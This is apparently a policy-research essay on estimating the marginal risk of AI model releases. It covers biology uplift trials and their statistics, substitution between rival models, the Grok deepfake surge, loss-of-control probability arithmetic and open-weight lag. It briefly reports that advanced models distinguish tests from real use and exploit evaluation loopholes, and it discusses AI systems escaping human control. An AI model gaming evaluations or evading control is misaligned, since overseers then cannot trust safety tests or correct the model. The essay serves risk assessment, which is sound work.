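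A common rule can't recall weights that are already public, and a country that adopts such a rule alone faces much the same problem as a company that pauses alone. In his 1984 book, Parfit discusses a conditional agreement in which each party promises to cooperate only if all the others make the same promise, so nobody has to go first. But each party has to trust the others to keep their promises, and Karnofsky acknowledges that Anthropic has difficulty finding out even what protections its competitors use.

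### Estimating the total

Any limit on total risk, whether for one developer or for all, requires an estimate of that risk. Industries with long records can produce one. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, considers how likely a medical device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to harm a patient, and how many patients use the device. Nobody has comparable records for catastrophes caused by language models. The Berkeley researchers acknowledge that estimates for rare or new kinds of disaster may produce only a very broad range. If a company's limit is a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and credible estimates for its model run from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, the company could defend either releasing the model or withholding it.

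Many companies therefore use capability thresholds, which treat a model's ability as a rough substitute for risk. Ability is easier to test, but the results are still uncertain. Suppose a threshold allows a model to raise novices' success rate by up to 5 percentage points, and a trial finds an increase of 3 points, with a plausible range of 0 to 7. The model passes if the company uses the average and fails if it uses the top of the range. When the range overlaps the threshold, the Berkeley researchers recommend a larger trial, which would narrow the range but would not measure how many people would attempt an attack.

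The uncertainty can last for months, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. More than nine months after the company strengthened the model's safeguards as a precaution, Karnofsky wrote that it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomized trial. The Berkeley researchers would err on the side of safety in such a case and accept thresholds that are "good, not perfect". Karnofsky concludes instead that a company that had promised to pause as soon as it could not rule out danger would have to stop long before it had the evidence to convince others to stop too.

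## How much language models add beyond search engines and textbooks

Whichever baseline a developer prefers, it needs evidence of what people can do with a model that they could not do without it. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, can't provide this evidence because they measure only the model's performance. Uplift trials come closer to providing it because they measure how people perform.

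### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the malicious users they are worried about, usually novices in the field. They randomly assign each person to one of two groups. The control group may use search engines, textbooks and websites, and the other group may also use one or more language models. Everyone attempts the same task, which is either a harmless stand-in for something dangerous or a written plan that nobody will carry out. Graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had a model, and the difference between the groups' scores is the uplift.

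Without random assignment, the people who chose to use a model might also be the more capable ones. Giving the control group internet access matters just as much. A trial that compared novices who had a model with novices who had nothing would overstate the model's contribution by including help they could have found on Wikipedia. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues for comparing a model with the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet.

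Researchers report uplift in several ways that are easy to confuse. If a model raises the success rate from 50% to 75%, the difference is 25 percentage points and the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. The odds ratio is 3, because the odds of success rise from 1:1 to 3:1. Assessors of marginal risk need the difference in percentage points, because doubling a success rate of 0.1% adds one success per thousand attempts, while doubling a rate of 5% adds fifty.

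### From the first planning trials to Claude Opus 4

The first well-known trials appeared in early 2024 and tested the planning of biological attacks. Mouton, Lucas and Guest, at the research organization RAND, found no statistically significant difference between plans written with language models and those written with the internet alone. OpenAI ran a trial with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and gave some people in each group GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the model raised the experts' average score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. These results supported the case against restricting models at the time, but the models tested are now several generations old.

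Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot in 2024, in which eight people followed fairly basic biology protocols with or without Claude. Anthropic found no evidence that Claude helped. However, everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, so there was little room for a model to improve the results. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many experts believed.

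A later trial by Anthropic influenced an actual release. The company described the trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a document on how it tested the two models before releasing them in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

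The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each with a margin of 11 to 13 points. The uplift was 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic had judged beforehand that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic considered it close enough that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

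The caution was reasonable because the groups were too small to estimate the ratio precisely. If the control group's true average were at the bottom of its stated margin, 12%, Opus 4's score would be about 5.3 times as high, which is above both of Anthropic's limits. If it were at the top, 38%, Opus 4's score would be only 1.7 times as high, which is below both. The upper limit was also a poor test for this task, because with a control average of 25%, even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as high.

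The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the nonprofit's July comparison of seven AI companies, credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

### Novices working at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. The researchers came mainly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio. Participants with AI could use several models from early to mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Claude Opus 4. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The control group used the internet with Google's AI summaries switched off.

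The models raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. The paper's headline figure is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio. Its 95% confidence interval is 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain.

The design was looser than that of a standard randomized trial. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating in a fixed order between using models and not using them. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with or without models. Much of the evidence therefore comes from a few people who answered many questions.

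Models did not help on one set of problems, where the control group scored 58% and the group with models scored a statistically similar 53%. The researchers suspect this is because they had given everyone a published paper containing the key information. An accidental omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the result. If the paper does explain the lack of advantage, models help partly by finding the right source, and a person who already has it gains less.

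Novices with models also outscored experts without them on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores for comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. It is more informative to compare the novices with the models alone, which often scored higher. The novices were not getting everything the models could offer, so uplift could grow as people get better at using AI, even if the models stay the same.

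### Novices working in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for the research organization Active Site. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. They received safety training but no instruction in the tasks. Earlier laboratory trials had involved ten people or fewer, or had tested only short tasks.

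The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group with language models and 76 to a control group. The first group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The control group could use the internet, but firewalls blocked every known AI tool, including AI summaries in search engines. The researchers registered their main measure of success before the trial began, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models, was one of two funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

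The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Slightly fewer people did so with models than without them (first row of the table). A P value is the probability of a result at least this favorable to the models if they made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P value |
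|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Completed the first central task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| The same task, counting only people with near-complete attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The last row is the only statistically significant result in the table, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. It excludes 25 people who quit or missed too many sessions, so the remaining groups may be less comparable than the original randomly assigned groups. The researchers also tested several tasks, and each additional test makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance.

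There were other signs that the models helped. People with models finished the first central task about six days earlier on average. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps across four of the five tasks, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they designed after seeing the data, they combined results across tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so models may have slightly lowered success, but they are unlikely to have raised it by a large amount.

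Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models came to think the models were helping them less, while the control group increasingly believed models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Why a null result is not proof of no uplift

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Active Site's trial had less power than its designers intended because so few people in either group succeeded. The designers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% without models and 27% with them.

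When success is rare, chance results from a few people can hide a large relative effect. If a model raises the true success rate from 5% to 10%, a study with 75 people in each group would expect about four successes without the model and seven or eight with it. The usual two-sided test would find a significant difference only about one time in five, even though the success rate had doubled. An 80% chance of detecting the doubling would require about 435 people in each group. With 75 in each group, the model would have to raise the rate from 5% to about 20% for the same chance of detection.

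Hong and colleagues made a similar calculation for their own trial. They had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from the control group's 6.6% to about 12%. They had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

The confidence interval is more useful than the word "null" because it shows which effects the trial can exclude. For the main measure, the ratio between the groups' success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Multiplying the control group's rate by 2.62 gives about 17%, so the trial does not rule out a gain of 10 percentage points. A gain that large would matter a great deal if many people attempted an attack. The trial does make a fivefold increase very unlikely for novices like these, though some people expected that kind of result from benchmark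 scores.

A significant result in a planning trial is consistent with a null result in a laboratory trial, because the two trials measured different things. A null result from a trial with low power should not much change the minds of people who already had reasons to expect moderate uplift, or none, but low power is not evidence that the models helped.

### Planning, advice and hands-on skill

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people usually acquire by practice or from a mentor. If it is the main obstacle to a biological attack, improvements in written advice will add little. The laboratory trial seemed to support the view that tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, but later work has made this less certain.

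Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They focused on a task that required participants to make certain choices before starting the hands-on work. In the original analysis, 56 participants with models had passed this stage and 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed during the hands-on work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had ended up working with choices that could have succeeded. Of those 29, 41% succeeded, about twice the rate the original figures implied.

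Models had caused some of these failures by giving wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes and handled badly written questions better, so they think a new trial could show more uplift. That is plausible, but 41% may be too optimistic an estimate for everyone else. The people who made the right choices may also have been more careful, and better advice would not necessarily have made the others as successful.

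*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak 2026), by scientists at SecureBio, argues that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only foundational laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience as a protection. It gets some support from Active Site's control group, where more than half of the novices completed the first central task without AI or a teacher, although the researchers had expected the task to be difficult. The very low rate of completing all three central tasks is evidence against the paper's argument.

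Even a perfect laboratory trial would omit much of what an attacker has to do. Active Site provided the building, equipment and supplies, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to do all this without being caught. The omissions do not all bias the result in the same direction, because a real attacker could also work for longer than eight weeks, study at night and recruit an experienced friend, none of which the trial allowed.

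A trial can measure laboratory uplift, but an assessor has to use judgment to estimate how much that uplift adds to the risk of harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. In their opinion, then, harm rises much less than proportionally with novices' success in a laboratory.

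### Models change faster than trials can follow

Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, according to METR (2026), an evaluation organization. One of METR's researchers helped lead the trial, which took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run and cost $1.9 million. Companies often release a model only days or weeks after finishing it. When the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic's most capable public model was Claude Opus 4.6, which nobody in the trial had used.

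METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check how well faster tests, such as benchmarks, predict uplift. Companies would rely on the faster tests between trials. This works if a company can strengthen a model's safeguards after a trial finds a problem. It does not work for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, so their developers have the greatest need for trial evidence before release.

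Evidence of uplift can also lag behind the newest models. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it ran its planning trial only on models below the frontier, because it still had to decide which safeguards those models needed. It already applied the stronger safeguards to every model as capable as Opus 4, so another trial would not have changed them. Skipping the trial saves money, but as a result the company's table of evidence on Opus 4.6 gave the uplift figure for Opus 4.

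The company ran other trials on its strongest models later that year. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports average scores on a virology planning task ranging from 27% for the control group to 68% for Mythos Preview working as an agent. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6, so their plans were better but still far from sound.

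In June, Anthropic described trials of Claude Mythos 5 with experts rather than novices, meant to test whether the model could replace rare specialists. In one, seven chemists with PhDs had access to the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift, but three people are too few to show what chemists can normally do without a model. In another, five teams of three planned a catastrophic scenario. By their own estimate, the model gave them moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

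In a third exercise, six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, worked for 16 hours on a beneficial problem in plant science. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist outperformed all three pairs with a relevant specialist. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but every pair used Mythos 5, so there was no control group to check that estimate against. In September, outside reviewers at MCNAIR encouraged Anthropic to expand its human-run tests and to work with third parties on new ones.

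### Less direct evidence in cybersecurity

Most human studies in cybersecurity have not measured how much language models add beyond search engines and textbooks. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) surveyed 41 people who used AI in a capture-the-flag contest. Experienced users wrote more detailed prompts and got better results, while novices' vague prompts led to errors and failed tasks. Similarly, in biology studies, novices using models often did worse than the models could do alone.

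*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared a beginner who had AI help with people who had attempted a national competition. Because the study had only one beginner, we can't separate the model's contribution from the person's own talent. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) has a stronger design, with a target of 60 freelance developers who would each repair software vulnerabilities both with and without a model. The study measures help for defenders, which belongs in any estimate of marginal risk because it may prevent some of the attacks that a model enables.

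None of these three studies measures how much a model helps an attacker who already has a search engine, and Murray and colleagues' estimates of added cyber risk rest on expert judgment. Trials with human novices may also be less informative in cybersecurity than in biology, where a model can only give advice. A model working as an agent can carry out many steps of a cyberattack itself. Once it can carry out most of an attack, the person's skill matters less, and tests of the model alone or records of real attacks become better evidence.

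### AI answers inside the control group

A control group is supposed to show what people can do with ordinary tools, but search engines now include AI-written answers. Active Site used firewalls to remove these answers, and Zhang and colleagues used search settings, but neither removed the AI-written text on other websites.

Control participants can also break the rules by using AI, which can make the models look less useful than they are. If a tenth of a control group secretly used a model that doubled their success rate from 5% to 10%, the group's average would rise to 5.5%, and the measured uplift would fall from 5 percentage points to 4.5. Four of Active Site's 76 control participants admitted that they had occasionally used AI tools, but excluding them did not change the study's conclusions.

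A trial's result depends on whether the comparison group can see AI answers in its search results. Suppose a novice succeeds 5% of the time with no AI, 7% of the time with a search engine that includes AI answers, and 10% of the time with full access to a new model. A trial that blocks the AI answers would find 5 percentage points of uplift, which is the contribution of AI as a whole. A trial that allows them would find 3 points, which is what the new model adds for someone who searches the internet today. This second effect is harder to establish because it is smaller.

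Companies' published descriptions do not always make clear what they compared their models with. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 describes a control group with "basic internet resources", while the company's February 2026 report describes people who could use the internet "but not our models". The second description would allow a rival's chatbot, and if some of the control group used one, the 2.53-fold uplift was measured partly against other AI models.

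### What the results imply for each baseline

The null results of 2024 are no longer a reliable guide to how much a release adds beyond search engines and other existing tools. Models from 2025 clearly helped people answer biology questions at a computer, and probably helped them write better plans. A modest benefit in the laboratory is likely but unproven. Kapoor and colleagues suggested that information might not be the main obstacle, but this seems only partly right, since wrong information from the models explains some of the laboratory failures. Someone who wants to restrict a model can now cite evidence of uplift, but still needs to show that the model helps with the steps that would otherwise stop attackers.

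These trials gave their control groups only the internet, so a developer can learn much less from them about what its model adds to other models. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, but it tested only the models themselves, without human participants. Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison between models. It measured an uplift over the internet of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and, in an earlier round, 1.53 times for Claude Sonnet 3.7, so Opus 4's uplift was only about 1.65 times Sonnet 3.7's. A trial could measure the difference directly by adding a third group that used the best available open-weight model. METR notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that giving existing participants another model is straightforward. A separate group, however, would require more people.

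Trials that block the control group from using AI are best suited to a fixed baseline. Active Site's control group showed what novices could do in 2025 without language models, which nobody had good evidence of before. Researchers can repeat the tasks with newer models and compare the results with that baseline, even after it becomes impractical to find people who work without AI. But the baseline doesn't show what novices could do in 2021 or 2023, the years that OpenAI and Anthropic use in some of their thresholds. Anthropic says in its system card that it measured success relative to the tools of 2023, but its control group used the internet of 2025.

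For someone who judges total risk, the success rate of people with the model matters more than how far it exceeds the success rate of people without it. In Anthropic's 2024 pilot, the model added no measurable benefit, but nearly everyone could do the work. If the task had been dangerous, someone judging marginal risk would have cleared the model, while someone judging total risk would have been alarmed by how many people succeeded.

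## Whether one more release matters when a substitute exists

Uplift trials mostly compare a model with the internet, so they can't test the claim that a new model adds almost no risk when an equally capable one is already available. The claim is plausible if the models are interchangeable for the people who would misuse them. But it is hard to establish that they are, and some kinds of harm grow with each new model or user even if they are.

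### Three judgments about a rival's model

According to Williams and colleagues, before a company relaxes its safeguards because of a rival, it must judge that the rival's model is as capable of causing harm as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the company's safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Companies don't explain in their safety policies how they make these judgments.

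The company may overestimate how capable the rival's model is. Developers struggle to assess even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a rival's model, they may have to rely on published papers and press releases, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on tests that aren't comparable. Tse and colleagues add that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Companies can reduce the problem by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. If the rival's model is in fact less capable, criminals have no real substitute, and a company that relaxes its safeguards gives them capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere.

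The company may underestimate a rival's safeguards, because rivals keep some of their defenses secret and outside testers may not see all of them. Suppose a rival's model answers 30% of harmful test requests and the company's own answers 5%. A persistent criminal might still get less from the rival's model if the rival closes accounts after a few such requests. Williams and colleagues also doubt that companies have rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists a related question as unsolved: how to make different developers' standards for acceptable risk comparable.

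To judge overall risk, a company must define what counts as a "meaningful" increase, the word in OpenAI's policy, or a "small" one, the word in Anthropic's 2025 policy. It must also decide which safeguards it can reduce, and by how much, without exceeding that limit.

If a company has an 80% chance of getting each of the three judgments right, and its errors are independent, it has only a 51% chance of getting all three right. The errors may also be biased in one direction. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safety measures or underrate their competitors'. Either mistake makes competitors look worse by comparison, and that conclusion saves the company money.

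A mistake could also expose a company to legal liability. If the company had recognized a danger, protected against it and later weakened the protection, it would find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

### When misuse would stay level

Suppose the company is right that its rival has an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues give three conditions for the risk of misuse to stay the same if the company lowers its safeguards to match, though they don't present the list as complete. Malicious users must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

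A criminal may not know which model would help most, partly because information about dangerous abilities isn't always public. Someone planning an attack might try a famous chatbot and never hear of a more dangerous but obscure one. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a hosted chatbot to an open-weight model can require computing power and technical skill. If 70% of the people a company's model refuses know of a substitute, and 80% of those manage to switch, then 56% of the people refused use the substitute. The company's safeguards still stop the other 44%, even though the substitute is available to everyone.

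Researchers have found that people can sometimes do more harm with a combination of models than with any one of them. Suppose either of two models gives a criminal a 6% chance of success, but using both gives 8%. The second release then adds 2 percentage points, even though the two models score the same on every test.

Some malicious groups use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that they may use different ones at different stages of their work. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that Anthropic had flagged a group whose activity OpenAI had also disrupted. Such groups evidently know about several models and can switch between them, so they probably meet the first two conditions. Their behavior doesn't show that they achieved more with two models than they would have with one.

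### Two cases from sexual deepfakes

The best real-world evidence on substitution comes from sexual deepfakes, realistic AI-generated images and videos of real people made without their consent. Two cases give conflicting evidence on whether a substitute makes a restriction ineffective.

MrDeepfakes, a large forum for deepfake pornography, closed in 2025, about a week after the US Congress passed a law against such material. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) followed three other websites for a year and found that activity moved between platforms, with no sign of an overall slowdown. All three recorded more posting during that year than MrDeepfakes had in its seven years. Closing one forum apparently did little to reduce the harm.

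The second case began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X started asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Other tools could already do this, but Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that people had to find a tool, upload a picture, generate the image in private and then distribute it somewhere else. On X, a single public reply to Grok replaced all these steps.

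*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. It estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualized images of women. The surge started after Elon Musk, who controls X, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, so publicity mattered as well as convenience.

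The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) compares Grok directly with its substitutes. Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes, counted about 6,700 sexualized images an hour from Grok over one day, while the other five leading websites averaged 79. That average may be for each site or for all five together, but even if it is for each site, Grok produced about 17 times as many images as the five combined. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of image, but that could hardly explain so large a gap.

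On January 8, X limited the feature to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. Some people may have switched to Grok's separate app and website, which still let users make sexual images in private. A count of public posts would miss those images. The restrictions on X also didn't end the abuse. Fontana and colleagues studied a sample of about 50,000 conversations from February and March in which Grok produced an image, and estimated that about 3% resulted in a sexualized image of a real person without consent.

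The cases probably differ because their users differ. Members of a forum devoted to deepfakes are motivated enough to look for another one when it closes. Many Grok users may never have visited a specialized website, and they acted because the tool was in front of them. The existence of a substitute is therefore a better reason to relax safeguards against determined criminals than safeguards against people who act on impulse.

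### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

If every malicious person already has access to as much help as they can use, releasing another equally capable model would do little to increase misuse. The argument from substitutes is most convincing in this case.

Accidents are harms from a model that behaves in ways its developer didn't intend, for example by giving bad health advice or encouraging someone who is suicidal. The number of accidents depends on how many people use poorly protected models. Suppose such a model seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year. A careless company with 20 million users harms 200 people a year. If a second company with 50 million users relaxes its safeguards to the same level, it harms another 500. The total would stay the same only if the number of people using poorly protected models did not rise, for example because a new model only took users from an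 equally unsafe one.

Williams and colleagues suggest that structural risks may also grow with each deployment. These are harms caused by AI changing institutions and incentives, rather than by a single bad answer.

The existence of a substitute reduces the marginal risk of a release least when the risk is loss of control. One company's AI system would escape human control because of faults in that system and its protections, and a second company's system could escape for its own reasons. Several escaped systems might also make one another more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code.

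### How the risks combine

When each system carries a small, independent risk of catastrophe, the existence of other systems barely reduces the risk that one more adds. If two systems each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophic loss of control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99% (1 − 0.99²). The second system adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as the first. With ten such systems, the total is about 9.6%, and the tenth still adds 0.91 points.

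The result depends on independence. In general, the chance that at least one of two systems fails is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Developers use similar methods, so a hidden flaw in those methods could make both systems fail in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, either both fail or neither does, so the second system adds no risk and the total stays at 1%. If the presence of one system makes the other more likely to fail, the total can exceed 2%. Nobody has the data to say how closely the failures of different developers' systems are linked.

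The discount becomes much larger when catastrophe is already likely. In an online discussion of marginal risk, one commenter imagined developers who each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. In this scenario, the first such system has a 90% chance of causing catastrophe and a 10% chance of being safe and preventing later disasters.

| Developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
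|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds little because one of the other two would almost certainly have built the system anyway. If each developer's chance of building it were 10% instead of 80%, the total would rise from 9% with one developer to 17.1% with two and 24.39% with three. The third would add 7.29 points, about four-fifths of what the first adds.

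Even in the original example, 2.88 points is small only relative to the total. It is nearly three times the entire risk from one of the 1% systems above, and no ordinary safety regulator would accept a 2.88% chance of killing everyone.

The commenter acknowledged that the calculation leaves out possible coordination among developers, and that coordination becomes more fragile as their number grows. The calculation also assumes that a new competitor doesn't change how the others behave. Economists have begun to model that effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry's fixed resources among more companies shifts those resources toward speed. It also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies face a shared risk of disaster. The companies race indefinitely if the risk is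 low and don't race if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race could choose safe or unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's last choice. A game can't show how large the effect would be among real companies, but even a small one could matter. If the arrival of a third developer made the others hurry, and this raised the chance of a bad outcome from 90% to 92%, the total in the commenter's example would reach 91.26%. The third developer would then have added 4.86 percentage points instead of 2.88.

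A new developer might reduce the risk, for example by sharing better safety methods. But when companies base their safeguards on one another's, a careless newcomer affects more than its own users. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that this practice could weaken standards across companies.

### When either model would be enough

When two models are substitutes for misuse, their marginal risks can add up to less than the risk they create together. Suppose two companies release equivalent models, and either model alone would create a 1% chance of the same catastrophe because the same criminals would use whichever they could get. The risk is zero with neither model and 1% with one or both. Each company could then accurately report a marginal risk of zero, given the other's release, even though the two releases together add 1%.

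The same problem arises in law when two people carelessly start separate fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, argue that a person whose removal would have changed nothing may still have contributed to the damage. The "but for" test removes one person from the full group, and they propose looking at every smaller group as well.

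Their tool is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. One way to calculate it is to list every order in which the contributors could arrive, record what each adds on arrival, and take the average:

| Order of release | Added by model A | Added by model B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1% | 0% |
| B, then A | 0% | 1% |
| Average | 0.5% | 0.5% |

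Each company gets half the risk, and the shares add up to the full 1%. The method also works when the contributions are unequal. In one of Ferey and Dehez's examples, three firms pollute a pond where the fish die once the poison exceeds 75 units. One firm releases 50 units and the others 30 each, so the fish die only if the large polluter and at least one small one both contribute. The large polluter's share is two-thirds and each small one's is a sixth. Under the "but for" test, only the large polluter would be to blame, since removing either small one alone would not have saved the fish. A similar division could apply if a crime required one particular AI model and either of two interchangeable tools.

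In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) applied this method of dividing responsibility to GPT-2, which was released that year. If ten people each replicate the model and publish it, and the first publication does all the damage, each can say that the other nine would have done it anyway. The method assigns each of them a tenth of the damage. He argues that people who each try to maximize their Shapley value per dollar will together achieve more than people who each maximize the difference they make alone.

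This method is useful for dividing costs, but it can mislead a developer about the effect of a single release. If the other model's weights are already public, withholding an equivalent model prevents none of the 1% risk. A developer who gave up large benefits to avoid its 0.5% share would protect nobody, whatever its moral responsibility for the joint harm. Each share also shrinks as more companies release equivalent models. With ten such models, each company's share is 0.1%, so a company could fall below a limit on its share just because its rivals had released more models. A regulator would therefore need to limit the total risk as well.

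The added risk is zero only if the other model remains available. If there is a 30% chance that a rival will withdraw its hosted model or fix its safeguards before the criminals can act, the second release adds 0.3%.

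## How the baseline moves as capable models spread

When a company withdraws a hosted model or repairs its safeguards, the baseline falls for everyone else. More often the baseline rises, because abilities that few people could use one year reach many more the next. Researchers have tracked this rise closely in cybersecurity, where officials were reporting its effects by the autumn of 2026.

### Four ways an ability reaches more people

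Publishing a model's weights has the most lasting effect, because nobody can undo it. The largest open models need expensive hardware, but smaller ones soon catch up with them. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

Falling prices let people who already have access make more attempts. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 a year from now. Estimates vary widely with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

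Two models of similar ability can also differ greatly in price. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that performed similarly on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. With $1,000, someone could run 80 such tasks on Opus 4.5 or about 3,570 on V4-Pro.

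In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. A White House memorandum of April 2026 asserted that models distilled without permission do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true and gave the cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, as a counterexample. If distillation works well, a company that hosts its model without releasing the weights can still raise the open-weight baseline, because a rival may publish a model distilled from it. The company would have to count that possibility in its own marginal risk, even though it can't easily tell how much of the rival model's ability came from distillation and how much from the rival's own research.

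Criminals can also use a closed model without the developer's permission, through stolen accounts or resellers. This access is less reliable than having a downloaded model, because the developer can close the accounts it finds, but it lets criminals use models whose weights are not public.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Researchers usually measure the spread of capability as a lag, counting back to the date when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* with an index that puts general benchmark results from different years on a common scale. The leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When Moonshot published the weights on November 4, Kimi matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, although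 neither model had changed, because it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a stronger open model.

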